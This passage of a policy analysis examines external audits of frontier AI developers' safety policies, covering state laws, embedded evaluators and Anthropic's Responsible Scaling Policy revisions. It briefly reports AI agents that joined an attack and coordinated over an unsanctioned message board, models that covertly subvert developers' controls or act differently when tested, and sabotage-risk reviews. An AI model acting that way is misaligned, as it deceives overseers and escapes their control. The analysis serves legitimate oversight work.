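These audits all check whether developers comply with their safety policies. In a model evaluation, specialists give the model tasks, such as breaking into a test network, to measure what it can do and how it behaves. Neither the audit nor the evaluation can replace the other, because a developer can follow a weak policy and still release a dangerous model, or break a strict policy while releasing a harmless one.

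Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release misses much of the risk. A model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The risk also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An evaluator who follows this argument will study the company as well as the model, but may still never check whether the company classed its last policy change correctly.

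### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers in this way, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

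The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's duties, including the requirement that a developer publish and justify a material modification within 30 days. It applies to companies above the same computing power and revenue thresholds. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first crosses those thresholds if that is later, a developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act.

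The reference to section 10 gives the audit a wide scope, because that section requires developers to write a framework, comply with it, review it every year, and publish and justify material modifications. It also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. An Illinois auditor therefore has grounds to examine how a developer classified a change, whether its published reason was misleading, and whether staff followed the new text. The Act doesn't define "material modification", so auditors will have to interpret the term and may reach different conclusions.

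The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it published. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of papers.

The auditor must be competent, with experience employing or contracting people who know frontier AI safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result. Some of this wording came from late amendments. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, the amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about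 auditors' qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of proprietary information.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with the developer's rationale and recommendations for improvement. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. It must also disclose the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor saw, and any conflicts of interest.

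The report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Either office can ask to see the report, but the developer may again redact it, for trade secrets among other reasons. The Act also exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests. Legislators therefore apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, but the Act does not explain how.

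It also requires the two offices to review safety incident reports but not the audit reports, which could go unread like the NRC's summary reports.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. If an auditor examines each calendar year after it ends and takes four months, a revision made in February 2028 will first appear in a report around the end of April 2029, and the public may not see that report until late May. By then the developer may have released several models under the revised rule.

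A developer that fails to have an audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. The audit can still help the attorney general considerably, because a developer that breaks its own framework also commits a violation, and a list of material deviations would be a starting point for a case.

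### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reported that the bills establish a framework for independent evaluation and audits. Neither bill requires developers to undergo an audit, and SB 813 states this explicitly.

The more detailed of the two, California's AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. The state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 (text reproduced in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. A review of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would probably count as such an audit.

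A registered auditor may not have interests that would impair its independence, and may not audit a system that it designed or operated. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit. People working on an audit may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred the auditor from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final text allows job negotiations to start as soon as the audit ends.

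The Act requires auditors to disclose more about the limits of their audits than most other rules do. The report must list any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. If a company refused to show its board papers, readers of the report would learn that nobody had tested the official reason for a policy change. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, with no duty to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

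Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the fault, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and report content if they follow their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

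CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) adds a smaller group of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. The same agency must develop the criteria and application procedure by 1 January 2028. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the findings. An earlier version gave a company certified by such an organisation a presumption of reasonable care if it was later sued over harm. In the final text, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. This change removes one reason for developers to volunteer for audits and one reason to seek lenient ones.

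### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary and created no regulatory requirements.

The AI Accord's auditor clause is a single sentence. The companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that will assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must also ensure that the company fixes any problems. The clause does not require anyone to publish anything. The Accord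 does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and the companies will meet to set standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The wording "operating as intended" limits what such an assessment can reveal about a policy change. If a company cuts its monitoring from all of its internal model use to half, an evaluator could truthfully report that the reduced monitoring works as intended. An Illinois auditor would have to ask whether the company should have published and justified the reduction.

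### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Earlier that month, Anthropic had made a stronger promise, to give independent evaluators the access of an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive such access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. The company explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the material would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can read this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

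OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with four organisations. Depending on the task, these organisations can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether existing safeguards would notice |
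| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in training |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These investigations are useful, but none is designed to check whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework or properly justified a change to it. METR's work on monitoring comes closest, because it covers a safeguard in use.

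Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work. This right is valuable because the public can give less weight to a favourable report if it knows what the evaluators could not see.

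The evaluators' access has considerable limits. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance to talk with Apollo's team, and if other employees approach the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, includes her criticism and OpenAI's reply that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that the company expects to deepen them.

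Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. On the published terms he is right, since an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague. The restriction matters especially for policy changes, because someone who knows that a published justification is false may not be on the approved list and is unlikely to come forward if the company must be told about the conversation first. The FAA's rules against interfering with Boeing's unit members address a similar problem, but neither Illinois nor California protects outside AI auditors from pressure by the company they audit.

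### What outsiders had reviewed by December 2026

Anthropic says that METR carried out several reviews of its Risk Reports, the company's own assessments of the dangers from its models, in the year before October 2026. An early review, from October 2025, covered a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR's reviewers saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. They agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they criticised parts of Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

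Such a review tests a developer's reasoning in a way that no reader of the public report could. It assesses whether a conclusion about risk is sound, but it does not check whether staff kept each commitment in the company's framework.

OpenAI also cites the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example of its work with evaluators. In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had coordinated over an unsanctioned message board. The investigation examined what the agents did and why, but again did not test whether the company had followed its policy.

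By early December 2026, no developer appeared to have published a completed outside review of whether it followed its whole safety framework. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI had only just begun work, and their reports were still to come. Claims about how well external audits of AI safety policies work therefore rest on proposals and on experience from other fields.

### Proposals for compliance reviews

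The most detailed proposal for this kind of audit is *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* by Homewood and colleagues (2025). They define such a review as an independent outsider's assessment of whether a company is complying with its framework, and expect it to improve compliance and reassure both the company's board and the public. They also note that a reviewer can leak secrets, that the review takes money and staff time, and that a bad result can damage the company's reputation.

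They then consider six design questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer may use, how the reviewer judges compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect later decisions, and when the review takes place. For each question, they describe a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. A company could start with a modest review and expand it as it gains experience.

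Compliance is hard to judge when a company's promises are vague. A reviewer can say yes or no to whether outside testers had the model for four weeks, but to assess a promise of "adequate safeguards", the reviewer must either accept the company's idea of adequacy or substitute another. Companies that write vaguer promises to reduce their legal risk will therefore also get less informative audits.

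Timing matters even more when a policy changes. An annual review, like the one in Illinois, finds a bad revision after the company has relied on it. If the framework required a short review each time the company changed a safeguard and before it released a model under the revised policy, the reviewer could object while the company still had a choice, as NRC inspectors could have done at San Onofre in 2009.

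*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as outsiders using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves, ranging from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous verification that should withstand a company's attempt to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

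A stated level of assurance would keep readers from misjudging how thorough an audit was, which is a common mistake. A finding of "no material deviations" means little if the auditor spent two weeks reading documents the company selected, and much more if the auditor could search the company's systems freely for a year. SB 315 requires a report to describe its methods, which lets experts tell the difference but gives other readers no simple scale.

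Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify before reporting publicly. Apollo designed this approach for the risk that models covertly subvert their developers, but it suits policy revisions well. For example, if a developer claimed that its own tests now detect everything that four weeks of outside testing would detect, evaluators could check by running both on the same model. Apollo warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they have poor access, few resources or no influence on real decisions.

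### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

The main objection to all these schemes is that an auditor who depends on a company for work will avoid upsetting it. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result does not remove this incentive, because the company can hire another auditor next year. The market is also very small. If ten developers crossed the Illinois thresholds, an auditor who lost one client would lose a tenth of the possible customers.

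Gujarat provides the best evidence on this problem too. Alongside the trial of extra inspections described earlier, the same researchers tested a reform of private pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports that test. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

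The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different audit system for two years. They chose the auditors for these plants at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent team revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, so an auditor who invented figures risked being caught. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The remaining plants kept the old system, and the researchers had emissions at those plants measured independently too.

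Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

The plants then polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is evidence that honest reports change what firms do. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives, rather than a lack of skill, explain the less truthful reports.

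The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fee or the repeat measurements. A second team could also put a probe in the same chimney, whereas no instrument measures whether a policy change was material. A second auditor could still re-read the same files and check the same dates, and would quickly find out if, for example, outside testers had received a model three days before release when the first auditor had reported four weeks.

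### How often inspectors fault financial audits

Financial auditing is the obvious comparison, since American companies also hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those firms. Its inspectors select completed audits and read the auditors' working papers. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it.

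They found such deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rates were 26 percent and 20 percent. The board chooses many audits for review because they are riskier, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The accounts may be correct even when an audit is deficient, because a deficiency means only that the auditor did not do enough work to know.

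These rates can support either side. They show that even in a mature profession with detailed standards, licences and the threat of lawsuits, auditors often sign opinions based on too little evidence. But the public knows this only because an inspector reviews their work, and the largest firms did better in the later year. An AI developer's auditor will have fewer standards to follow, and under present laws nobody will regularly review its files. The figures also cast some doubt on California's decision to accept accountants' professional standards in place of its own rules.

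### Which safeguards the AI rules adopt

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Developer | Company under audit | Company |
| Who pays | Central pool, fixed fee | Developer, whatever the result | Company under audit; designated verifiers may not tie fees to results | Not specified |
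| Who rechecks the work | Independent team, on a random sample | Nobody | State, if it pursues a complaint | Not specified |
| Who receives the report | Regulator | Developer; then the public and the state, with redactions | Company under audit | Committee of the company's board |
| Financial ties | Fixed fee and random assignment limit them | Prohibited in both directions | Prohibited if they would impair independence | Auditor must be "independent" |

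The AI rules deal with conflicts of interest mostly by prohibiting particular ties. They leave out the features of the Gujarat system that gave auditors a reason to report honestly: selection by someone other than the audited company, money from a common pool and routine rechecks. Complaints are a weak substitute for rechecks, because a company that receives a flattering report has no reason to complain and outsiders may never see the report.

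Illinois could add these features fairly easily. The Act already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could let the same fund pay auditors, and the emergency management agency could assign them from an approved list. With so few developers and auditors, random assignment would sometimes pair an auditor with a former client, so the agency would need to exclude those pairings. It could also have a second auditor recheck one audit a year. That would cost far less than duplicating every audit, and no auditor would know in advance which one the agency would pick.

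### Secrecy and scarce expertise

Developers can reasonably object that auditors would see valuable secrets, such as training methods and unreleased models. Homewood and colleagues take this risk seriously and think practices from other industries can partly reduce it. NRC inspectors routinely read working documents at the plant without taking copies away, and SB 315 lets a developer require the same of auditors.

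This solution makes it harder to check the auditor's work. If an Illinois developer forbids copying and limits notes, the auditor leaves with few working papers, and a second auditor has to start again. California's ten-year retention rule has the opposite effect, but it covers only audits of compliance with Californian law. A locked archive on the developer's premises, containing exactly the documents that the auditor read, would let the developer keep control of its secrets and let an inspector later see what evidence the auditor had.

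The shortage of qualified people is a harder problem. METR is working for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and there are few organisations like it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

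Six people working full time would put in about 10,000 hours a year, eight times what the NRC now plans to spend inspecting a typical two-reactor site. The team is therefore not small by the standards of other regulators, but NRC inspectors have detailed procedures and decades of experience with similar plants, while METR's staff have to develop many of their methods as they go. Krell is probably right that they cannot cover everything a frontier developer does.

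An accounting firm with a few technical advisers could do a compliance audit, because comparing versions of a policy, tracing who approved a change and checking the dates of tests are ordinary audit work. Scarce specialists could then concentrate on questions that need their expertise, such as whether a company's own tests are as sensitive as it claims.

Critics also complain that auditors have no agreed standards to apply. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would create distrust. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argued that the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law depend on prerequisites that the proposal does not state.

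The complaint is much stronger for judgements about risk than for compliance. There is not yet an accepted test for whether a model is safe enough to release, but auditors can already check whether a developer kept its promises by using the developer's own framework. Under the Accord, the companies that the auditors will assess also meet to write the remaining standards. They have the technical knowledge to do this, but also an interest in choosing standards they already meet.

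## The four elements applied to one AI policy revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite of the safety framework it had followed since 2023. Its procedure required approval from its board but not from a regulator. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons, so outsiders can use this case to test the four elements that regulators apply to reactors and aircraft: records, summaries, samples and sanctions.

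### What version 3.0 changed

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

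Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay only for "highly capable" models, defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs. In other situations it may go ahead, but it has to explain in a published Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks.

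| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | No training or release, with an exception for rivals' behaviour | Delay in two situations |
| Protection against theft of a model by a state | Required at a later capability level | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Model able to do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's work | Company must show in writing how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold removed |
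| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months, plus a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but the revision weakened what it had promised to do about more capable future models.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The second was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that the company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called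 the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old policy was distorting the company's own risk assessments. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical article, quotes him on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities."

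Critics focused on Anthropic dropping its promise to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company had released one first, which *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as the main change. Williams and Freund also disliked this at first. They argued that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report admitting high risk would not have the same effect. They later viewed the revision more favourably because they thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

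Anthropic's reasons explain why it might not have kept the old pledge, but they do not show that it would be safe to release a model the pledge would have stopped. An auditor could check whether these were the company's real reasons without determining whether such a release would be safe.

### Which document the law covers

SB 53's duty to publish and justify material modifications probably did not apply to version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, even though dropping a pledge to pause looks like a clearly material change. This is because Anthropic keeps that policy separate from the document it wrote to comply with the law. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and announced that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic still described the arrangement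 this way in July 2026 on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its commitments.

The February announcement mentions the compliance framework only as one of the documents that address legal requirements, and does not mention any change to the framework. If the framework contained a similar pledge, Anthropic had to keep it or justify changing it. Otherwise, SB 53 did not require the company to give the public a justification for dropping the pledge.

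The law could still affect the voluntary policy indirectly. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", so its status is somewhat arguable. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to what a developer writes outside its compliance framework.

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 kept developers from abandoning their safety commitments "quietly". This is true of commitments in the document the law covers. A promise made only in a voluntary policy is like the backup pump that a licensee never wrote into its safety analysis report, because the rule on changes does not apply to it. An Illinois auditor who checked only the compliance framework could find nothing wrong in a year when the company dropped its best-known pledge.

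A good argument for keeping two documents is that developers would promise only what the law required if every voluntary promise carried a legal penalty. The legal document can also be broader. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its voluntary policy but kept them among the risks its compliance framework covers.

A regulator could keep this benefit by requiring any developer that changes a voluntary safety commitment to state whether its compliance framework contains an equivalent, and whether it has changed that too. Readers would then know what was still binding, without the voluntary commitment itself becoming mandatory.

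Such a statement would also help with changes to the compliance framework. Anthropic's December 2025 description of the framework's contents did not include harmful manipulation, but the description on the Transparency Hub in July 2026 did. Anthropic may have extended the framework or only described it more fully.

### A record for each changed commitment

The change record, summary entry, sampling plan and scale of sanctions below are original designs based on nuclear and aviation practice. No law prescribes them, and they are not part of Anthropic's policy.

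A developer would fill in one record for each commitment it changed, before the change took effect. For the pledge to pause, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards; exact wording, including the exception for rivals |
| New text | Delay only for highly capable models, in two situations; exact wording |
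| Commitment affected | What Anthropic must do if its safeguards are inadequate |
| Classification | Weakening |
| Reasons | Ambiguous thresholds, political climate, safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone; evidence attached for each |
| Dissent | Objections from staff, directors or trustees, with the company's reply |
| Approver | Board, on a proposal by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
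| Legal counterpart | Equivalent passage in the compliance framework, and whether it has changed |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

The record has to include the old text's exceptions. Leaving out the footnote about rivals would make the old pledge look firmer than it was and exaggerate the weakening. The footnote lets readers see that Anthropic reversed its starting point. It used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. For the most demanding safeguards, it now starts lower and will do more if it has a clear lead or its rivals do more.

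Separate records also prevent a company from hiding a weakening behind an improvement. Under 50.59, a licensee may not offset a higher chance of an accident with milder consequences, and the same principle applies here. The new Risk Reports may well make up for the lost pledge, as Williams and Freund came close to concluding, but that is a judgement about the whole policy. The record for the pledge should still classify the change as a weakening.

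Small changes are easy to overlook when a policy is rewritten. In October 2024 Anthropic promised to publish each new version of its policy before it took effect. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. This change does readers very little harm, but Anthropic did not mention it in the change log or the announcement.

The dissent field would probably meet the most resistance, because employees may hesitate to record an objection where a regulator can read it. The developer could record objections without names. An auditor could then see which reasons colleagues had questioned, much as the NRC's revision history includes a formal staff dissent over the shorter inspection. Neither version 3.0 nor its announcement mentions any dissent.

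### A summary that shows a weakening

The change log in version 3.0 has two sentences about the rewrite, which describe it as comprehensive and refer readers to the announcement for a summary. The announcement explains at length why Anthropic restructured the policy but never uses the word "pause". According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky described the move away from implied commitments to pause as the biggest change in version 3.0. A reader could find this change in the policy's introduction and its appendix on competitors, but would have to know the old text to understand its significance.

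Anthropic's policy web page links to a marked-up comparison for several smaller updates but not for version 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a comparison would have marked almost every line and been of limited use, which makes a good summary more important.

An entry in a summary report for version 3.0 could read:

> **Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause on 24 February 2026.** It had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, unless a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. It now promises to delay only highly capable models, and only if it has a clear lead or all competitors with such models have strong safeguards. In other cases it may proceed and publish its reasoning. It made the change because it found its thresholds ambiguous, saw little prospect of regulation, and doubted that it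 could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. The equivalent passage in the compliance framework [does not exist / is unchanged / changed on [date]].

This entry is about 100 words long, and its first line shows that the company has promised less. Readers don't have to agree that the change was bad.

An earlier revision shows why the heading matters. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The change log disclosed this, but under the heading "Iterative Commitment", which referred to a new promise to review the thresholds. The company's web page described the new promise but not the dropped one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked what a commitment meant if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson replied,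 correctly, that the company had a defined process for updates, but did not address how clearly it had reported this one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In its change log, Anthropic explains that it will share completely unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, because some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. This entry is informative because it includes the old rule, the new rule and the reason. A reader can see that internal openness has been reduced and judge whether the reason is good.

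Classification is harder when a company clarifies an ambiguous sentence. In version 3.0 the threshold for automated AI research was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the first reading. Productivity may well double before the pace of progress does, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. The clarification therefore raised the threshold for anyone who had taken it to mean productivity.

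This threshold determines which models count as highly capable, and so when the promises of delay and mandatory external review apply. Anthropic wrote in the change log that the April update involved "some substantive changes" but was mostly clarification, and on its web page that neither main change significantly altered the substance. A useful rule would classify a clarification by comparing it with the strictest reasonable reading of the old text. The company could still explain that it had always meant a looser reading.

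### Reading every revision and sampling the decisions

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An auditor could compare all five line by line in a few days, so they would not need to sample revisions.

But what a safety policy means in practice depends mostly on decisions that don't change its text. Staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether a trusted customer may bypass a safeguard, and what an unclear sentence requires. Version 3.0 expressly gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of interpreting the policy. Anthropic may also depart from the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report if it tracks the departure and reports it when noteworthy.

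Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, gives an idea of what such decisions look like. The company found four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without first updating the policy.
- It left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some evaluations.
- It did not design its tests in one area to establish the required safety margin.

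Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay does seem minor. It responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between them from three months to six, and it replaced the specific safety margin with a more general requirement. These changes may have been sensible corrections to badly designed rules, but an auditor who sees a missed requirement followed by a looser one should still review both decisions together.

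A comparison of the two policy texts would also not reveal a decision Anthropic made about a capability threshold in February 2026. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. The timing does not prove that one decision caused the other, since Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year. Anthropic also voluntarily published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

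A developer might make 10 threshold findings and 300 smaller decisions in a year. These figures are invented, but they are enough to work out a plan:

| Decisions | Number | How many to read |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold findings | 10 | All |
| Exceptions and interpretations, chosen by risk | Up to 300 | 20, mainly from the weeks before a release or revision |
| Exceptions and interpretations, chosen at random | The same 300 | 60 |

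If 15 of the 300 smaller decisions were wrong, the random sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only 3 were wrong, the chance would fall to 49%. The random sample would also let the auditor estimate the overall error rate. At about five hours each, the 90 readings would take 450 hours, less than a twentieth of a six-person team's working year.

The plan works only if the developer's staff log each exception or interpretation when they make it, with a sentence or two of reasons. Karnofsky's description of the work suggests this is feasible, since the Responsible Scaling Officer already took part in many decisions across the company about customer exemptions and safeguards.

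Version 3.0 provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments, but the review deliberately excludes substantive outcomes. A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right people approved a threshold finding without checking whether the evidence supported it. Adding the sample described above would extend a review that Anthropic has already accepted.

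### Matching the sanction to the error

A regulator should not punish a developer for openly weakening its policy. If it fined every weakening, developers would write vaguer policies from the start. It should base sanctions on failures in how the developer made, recorded or explained the change.

| Error | Response |
|---|---|
| Honest misclassification or an unclear summary | Correct the record and publish the correction |
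| Change without the required approval, or release of a model before the record was complete | Restore the old text until the company makes the decision properly |
| Reason the company knew to be false, or a concealed weakening | Penalty, in proportion to what the company gained |
| Repeated or deliberate errors | Loss of the right to self-approve changes for a fixed period |

The public evidence supports the mildest response to version 3.0. Anthropic published the new text and explained its reasons, but the change log should have said that the company was dropping the pledge. A corrected entry would fix that omission. A penalty would require evidence that the published reasons were false, and nobody has produced any.

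Restoring the old text works best for precise rules. If a company had shortened outside testing without its board's approval, it could return to four weeks of testing for its next model. Restoring Anthropic's old pledge would be much harder, because the pledge's exception depended on what rivals were doing and the company had never fully defined its later safety levels. A regulator would first have to decide what the restored pledge required.

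The regulator would take away the developer's right to approve its own changes, much as the FAA did when it decided to issue Boeing's airworthiness certificates itself. For perhaps a year, the developer would need the regulator's consent before weakening any safety commitment, though it could still strengthen one immediately. The regulator should publish in advance the conditions for returning the right, since the FAA could not produce its own criteria when officials wanted to restore Boeing's authority. American AI regulators could not impose this sanction today. The FAA withdrew a power it had delegated, but AI developers did not get their power to revise policies from the state. Legislators would first have to require developers to get approval.

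### Reporting intervals

Reactor licensees may wait 24 months to report a change. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that rate continued, a two-year interval would span six doublings:

| Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
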